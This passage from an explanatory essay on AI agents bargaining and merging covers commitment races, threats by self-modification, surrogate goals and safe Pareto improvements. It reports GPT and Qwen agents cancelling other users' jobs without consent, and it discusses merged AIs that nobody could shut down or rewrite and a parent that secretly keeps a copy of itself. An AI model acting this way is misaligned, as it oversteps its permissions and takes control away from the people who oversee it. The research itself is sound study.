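After three independent observations like this one, all in Alice's favour, her weight would be 729 times Bob's, and Bob would want to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell note that such agreements depend on both sides remaining willing to honour them once the implicit bets are settled. A merged AI that already holds all the assets may not need its parents' cooperation. But human owners who could still shut it down or retrain it could demand better terms, and Critch and Russell leave that case to future work.

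Different degrees of patience cause a similar problem. Suppose the two agents with logarithmic utility share 100 new units every year. One values next year's utility at 90 per cent of this year's, and the other at 50 per cent. If they start with equal weights, the patient agent gets 50 units in the first year and about 85 in the fourth. The merged agent must therefore track how long ago the merger happened. The title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general point that the rewards must depend on history as well as on the present situation.

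### A committed demand for a larger weight

After a merger, neither parent has any assets left to withhold, so neither can hold up the other. But they must first agree on the weight w, and merging does not protect that negotiation against committed demands. In the example with 100 units, an agent that would have committed to demanding 60 per cent of the units can instead commit to demanding a weight of 0.6.

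Suppose conflict will leave each agent with only 20 units if the two fail to merge. One agent binds itself to reject any successor that gives it a weight below 0.75. The other would get 25 units by agreeing and 20 by refusing, so it agrees if it considers only the consequences of its present choice. Inspecting the successor's code does not protect the second agent, because inspection only confirms that the successor will carry out the unfair bargain. If both agents bind themselves to incompatible weights, they do not merge.

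Like a bond or the purchase of an asset, a merger has to come before the investment. Once the seller in the adaptation game has spent its $8,000, the buyer can commit to demanding nearly all the weight in the merged objective.

Agents might avoid haggling over weights by basing them on the likely outcome of a fight. In Alexander's story, the paperclip AI gets 60 per cent because it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. By settling, both sides avoid the damage of war and the risk of defeat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's similar observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning. The paper acknowledges that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power".

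This rule rewards an agent for building weapons before the talks. Suppose each agent's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on arms, this chance becomes its weight, and this spending comes out of the 100 units.

| First agent's arms | Second agent's arms | Left to share | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
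| 25 | 10 | 65 | 46.4 | 18.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

When both spend 25, neither can gain by spending more or less. They merge without a fight, but they have spent half of what they had on weapons that nobody uses. Both would do better to merge before arming, or to agree that weapons won't count. The second option requires them to settle what each would have had without threats, which is the baseline problem again.

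An agent might also make threats by changing itself instead of buying weapons. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could modify or bind themselves to produce things that others consider bad unless the others give them more resources, and that such threats might be hard to prevent. A merger would make the gains from a successful threat permanent, because the new AI would keep giving the threatener's objectives the extra weight won by the threat.

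### Low-cost coordination and copies of one AI

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that merging could let AIs coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws among themselves as with people, because they would then have a reason to respect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to protect people by preserving today's laws would probably be futile.

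A second post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes a simpler route to the same result. Companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. If every worker were a copy of one AI that served the chief executive, the costs of conflicting goals would almost disappear. A company would not need to monitor staff for shirking, and it would not lose deals because one department hid information from another. Companies could become much larger, and Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI to outcompete the rest.

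These copies would not need explicit utility functions, and since they all serve one person, they would have no weights to bargain over. But outsiders would still have to deal with the company, which might be the only buyer for what they make.

Copies with the same goal can also coordinate badly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to send a job to one of two resources without seeing what the others chose. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B two. In all 24 runs of one condition with a Claude Haiku model, all nine agents chose A after learning that it was working again, so B sat idle and only six jobs were completed instead of eight. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by choosing B, but they had identical instructions and no way to decide who should switch.

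*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar pattern in a driving game, where agents running on the same model reacted alike to a shared warning. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but none of the agents did. A company run by copies of one model would therefore still need a way to divide up the work.

### Obstacles to a merger

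Dai's original proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function it can hand over. Today's language models have no such function written down, and whatever serves as their goals may be spread through the network along with everything else they have learned. The parents might still train a successor on examples of compromises both accept. But then w would no longer be a number they could read and check, and they might disagree about whether the successor had learned the right compromise.

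Verification may also be harder than Dai expected. According to *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, an agent cannot fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself, even one it built. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies only on proof therefore cannot show in general that a successor using the same system will reason correctly.

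The parents could accept weaker evidence, such as tests in a simulated environment, and transfer their assets in stages. They would also have to check each other, because a parent could secretly keep a copy of itself or some of its assets and later use them to make demands on the merged agent.

Dai's 2019 post on coordination describes a conflict between merging and human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't allow this, or with one that answers to different people. If two companies' AIs merged and one company's staff could rewrite the result, the other company's share of the merged objective would not be safe, but if nobody could rewrite it, both companies would lose control. Requiring both companies to approve every correction would give each a veto, which it could use to hold up the other. Dai concluded that safety methods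 meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

Merging can also harm third parties. If the agents of the two publishers in the printing-press example merged, the press owner would lose its only alternative customer on the site, just as if the second publisher had closed down. Alexander lists a united front against outsiders as an advantage of merging, but it leaves fewer parties competing to deal with those outsiders. Forethought lists intense concentration of power among the things that could prevent trade and compromise in future.

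### One shared agent or one for each user

None of these studies had two AI agents negotiate and build a joint successor. The closest evidence comes from comparing one agent that serves several people with a group in which each person has a separate agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes this comparison in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

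In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, programmers shared the equipment for testing code before a release, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, and friends placed a group order or booking. Paliskara and colleagues usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The results below are for two Claude models, with separate agents that could message each other.

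| Setting and measure | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

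For group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. In the computing setting, separate agents that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus and 2 per cent with Sonnet. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus agents did better without messages.

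Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing or acted too soon. As groups in the computing setting grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but when it committed, it had the request in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. There was also some open conflict. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus agents never did.

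Better procedures often closed the gap without a merger. In the software setting, separate agents reached 97 per cent of the best possible value when they had a leader, knew the order of priority and were told which change to drop. New instructions raised Opus's success in the clinic to 95.3 per cent, above the shared agent's 84.3 per cent. The shared agent might also have improved with the same instructions.

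These results show what a single decision-maker that sees all the requests can achieve once everyone has accepted it. Paliskara and colleagues supplied that agent and decided how to score its work, so nobody had to bargain over weights, hand over assets or verify a successor. A user whose jobs had low priority might have preferred a separate agent but could not refuse the shared one. No agent could commit to a demand before the others chose.

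Separate agents can do worse than a single agent even when they work on the same project. In CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts. Part of the advantage of a shared agent therefore comes from having fewer agents to coordinate rather than from reconciling their goals.

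A shared agent also has to keep its users' secrets from one another. *Muses-Bench* tested how well models do this, handle conflicting instructions, and schedule meetings for several people. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6 per cent, and no model scored above 64.8 per cent on scheduling. Grok 3 Mini scored 99.6 per cent for privacy but only 60.1 per cent for usefulness. Newer models may do better, but companies that still compete elsewhere would have good reason to hesitate before giving a merged agent all their information, which Dai's proposal requires.

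## Refusal policies and surrogate goals adopted in advance

Mergers, contracts and bonds all need a willing partner, but an agent can also protect itself alone by adopting a policy for answering demands before anyone makes one. The simplest policy is to refuse every unfair demand. Anyone who knows that the agent follows this policy has no reason to make an unfair demand, but the agent also loses every deal in which the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair.

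### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler policy for the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is the fair way to divide $10. It accepts any offer of $5 or more, and refuses lower offers just often enough that a proposer can't expect to gain by making them. If it refused every lower offer, it would get nothing from a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair, while a proposer who predicted that it would accept anything would offer very little.

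If the proposer demands $6 for itself, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, which it could have had by asking for the fair amount. For an offer of q dollars below $5, Yudkowsky gives the acceptance probability as

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever it demanded. The extra 0.01 makes greedier demands slightly worse.

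| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The drawback of the policy is that a demand for $6 leaves both sides with nothing at least one time in six. Small disagreements do much less harm, since a demand for $5.01 fails only about once in 500 times. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that the responder doesn't punish the proposer more heavily because an unequal offer could be an honest mistake.

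Nobody has derived this rule from a formal theory. Yudkowsky proposed it for agents that follow logical decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to choose the policy it would benefit most from having others predict. An agent that follows causal decision theory would have to bind itself to the rule beforehand.

### The same rule after an investment

In the adaptation game, a seller spends $8,000 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. A price of $15,000 gives each side a profit of $7,000. Suppose the seller considers this split fair and accepts a lower price with a probability just under $7,000 divided by the buyer's profit at that price.

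| Buyer's price | Buyer's gain if the seller accepts | Chance of acceptance | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 11 | 64% | Just under 7 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 17 | 41% | Just under 7 | −5.9 |
| 1 | 21 | 33% | Just under 7 | −7.7 |

A buyer that knows the policy before naming a price can do no better than 15. The seller then adapts the unit, because doing so makes it 7, compared with 5 for selling an unadapted one at an equal split.

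This result depends on what the seller counts as fair. If it ignored the 8 it had spent and split the value of the unit equally, the fair prices would be 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one. The seller would not adapt, because it would spend 8 to earn 6 more. The definition of fairness also matters when the investor chooses how much to spend. In the example with v = 20√i, an investor that keeps half the value spends 25, while one that keeps half the profit after costs spends the efficient 100, because the spending that maximizes its share also maximizes the joint profit. But the other side must know those costs, and the investor has a reason to exaggerate them.

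The table also shows that a buyer that demands too much loses almost nothing on average, while the seller can lose nearly everything it spent. Refusing more often would deter the buyer more. If the seller squared the acceptance probabilities, a buyer insisting on a price of 1 would average only 2.3. But more deals would then fail over honest disagreements too. An offer of 14 would be refused 23 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent.

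How often the seller must refuse depends on what a refusal costs the demander. If the demander would get F from a fair deal, D from its demand and o from no deal, the seller must accept with a probability below

(F − o) / (D − o)

Investors in the Arizona portrait game accepted too often to meet this condition. When o is at least as large as F, as in the tutoring game, no rate of refusal makes the demand unprofitable.

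### Racing to commit

A refusal policy deters a demander only if the demander learns of it before committing to its demand, so each side has a reason to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes how this can go wrong among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation arose. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent yields to commitments it already knows about, so it gains by committing before it learns of any, when it knows least.

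DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying commitments takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but this might not help, because each may fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

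The AIs could come into conflict even if both only wanted to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines one that treats any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution gives as bullying, and another that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they share 100 units, of which the first can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. Each AI would then see the other's demand for what it considers a fair share as bullying.

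One reply is that a sound agent would not yield merely because the other side moved first. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a proposer that demands $6 averages just under $5 however early it committed, so it gains nothing by committing first. But this deters only a proposer that knows whom it is facing and adjusts its demand. If a proposer must commit before it knows, demanding $9 brings it $9 from a responder that yields and $4.97 on average from one that follows the rule. It therefore does better than by demanding $5 if more than about one responder in 140 yields, and responders that follow the rule lose nearly half their deals. If they instead refused every offer below $5, demanding $9 would be the better choice only if more than 56 per cent of responders yielded.

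The proposer might also refuse to compromise, reasoning as the responder does that compromise would weaken its position. Two agents can therefore still clash even if neither is swayed by the other's commitments.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent need not commit in haste, because it can think for as long as it likes before it reads the other side's commitment. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh the value of thinking longer, but expects the advantage of moving first to make them commit sooner than they should. Kokotajlo also doubts that we can take much comfort from how rarely people get into costly fights, because an AI could bind itself by changing its code and might be harder to punish. None of this is evidence that such races will happen, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big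 one.

### Making failed bargains cheaper

If demands will sometimes clash anyway, agents can try to limit the damage by adding a harmless goal to their own as a target for threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, called the added goal a surrogate goal and described it as a "honeypot".

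In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. With this surrogate goal in place, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in 60 per cent of the time. Switching the threat cuts Bob's average loss from $380 to $180. Alice gets her way as often as before, and a refusal still costs her $100. The remaining $180 comes from Bob's concessions, which the surrogate goal is not meant to reduce.

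Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In their version, the players tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently from how the players do. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way.

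*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so whichever choice was better before is still better. The players don't have to agree on who would have won, because each does at least as well as before in every case. This particular change relies on payments between them and on an extra option that creates more value but nobody would normally choose.

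In simulated conflict, agents make their usual demands, but if talks fail they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a related method. If the agents' demands clash, each agent gets at least what it would have got by accepting the other's demand in full. For example, two AIs that had both locked in a demand for 60 per cent would each get 40 per cent.

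In a hold-up, this fallback saves surplus but does not restore the investor's share. Suppose the seller has adapted the unit and demands 15, while the buyer insists on paying 1. With no sale, the seller loses its 8 and the buyer gets nothing. With the fallback, the seller receives 1 and the buyer gains 7, as if each had given in. Their joint result improves from −8 to 0, but the seller still loses 7, so it would not have invested. The fallback also interferes with probabilistic refusal. The buyer gets 7 when the seller refuses, as much as from a fair deal, so the seller would have to refuse every low price.

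The other 14 of the unit's value goes to neither side, because giving it to them would change how they bargain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way to recover such savings by selling them to an outsider in advance. In another version of Chicken, the payoffs total 6, or −18 if both players dare. The players agree that if both dare, they will instead carry out one of the better outcomes and pay the outsider the 24 this saves, leaving each player with −9. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay 24/36, about 0.67, for the right to this payment. The players share that sum and still have the same reasons to avoid a clash.

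Neither player may commit to a strategy before the sale, since a promise to fight would raise the price. A counterparty that has already committed to a demand violates this condition. The sale would also not encourage the seller in a hold-up to invest, because the seller would receive its half of the sale price whether or not it invested.

### Objections to surrogate goals

Once a refusal no longer hurts Bob, he has a reason to tell his agent to refuse every time, which would cut his average loss from $180 to zero. If Alice foresees this, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. DiGiovanni therefore expects others to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't lead the agent to demand more.

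That condition could require an agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side declined to take part, or the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would decline. An agent that always demands 60 per cent meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the other side would decline. DiGiovanni leaves open which standard is necessary. The second is a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

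Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raises the problem of private information. Alice may not know how much Bob's agent minds burnt money, so she may prefer the threat she understands. Bob could make his agent slightly more willing to give in to the new threat, but then he would concede slightly more. He could instead make it less willing to give in to the original threat, but that is risky if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

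The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and a counterparty could commit to accepting only its favourite. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. In these games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

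A surrogate goal also works only if there is a threat to redirect. Alice uses the advertisements only as pressure, so burning money can replace them. A buyer that will pay only 1 is keeping its money, and no harmless substitute would please it as much.

### Whether the other side would believe it

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several methods for giving a language model a surrogate goal, and the best overall used three separate steps. The model first decided whether a message threatened to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, this method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent after further training. But Alice must also believe that Bob's agent works this way and that Bob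 will not switch the feature off.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, compares the ways AI systems might convince each other of their commitments with the ways firms do. A firm can sink money into specialised assets that its rivals can see, or appoint a manager whose job is to keep it in a market regardless of profit, and who will therefore fight a new entrant. A company could similarly delegate to an AI agent with different goals from its own, but a rival would have to verify those goals, which may be as hard as verifying the company's. Leskelä suggests training an agent for a single negotiation while the other side watches.

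The alternatives also have weaknesses. A much more capable arbitrator could inspect both sides, but might cost more than the deals are worth. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but respond badly to surprises. A good reputation is weak evidence once the stakes are high enough, because an agent may keep its word for years in order to break it when it has the most to gain.

Leskelä expects that promises to cooperate will be easier to prove than threats, because checking a commitment takes effort and the target of a threat can choose not to check. Crude automatic devices are an exception, because they suit destructive threats better than complicated trades. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that agents able to read each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive. A refusal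 policy also protects the seller only if the buyer checks it, and under the gentle version the buyer loses almost nothing by not checking.

Secure hardware might supply the proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to protect inventors, who must reveal an idea to sell it and then have nothing left to withhold. The inventor's and buyer's agents would negotiate inside the environment, which would delete everything if they failed to agree. In the model, an inventor who could earn 20 per cent of the idea's value without a deal receives 60 per cent with one. Ideas are no longer fully protected once they are valuable enough that the hardware providers would gain more by colluding to steal them than they would expect to lose if caught.

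Language models do not yet respond reliably to such proof. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act for inventors and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used messages describing secure hardware rather than real hardware.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
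| The environment is secure | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and a hardware check passed | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but a hardware check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but after a passed check seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. An agent with a genuine proof of its refusal policy might therefore fail to convince another agent, unless the other agent's company checked the proof with ordinary software and told its agent what to conclude.

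Some commitments do not require inspecting the other agent's internal workings. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others can see afterwards, such as a promise not to use certain actions. This is closer to how firms bind themselves. But detecting a breach does not undo it, so the promise still needs a penalty for breach, such as a bond that the agent's owner would lose.
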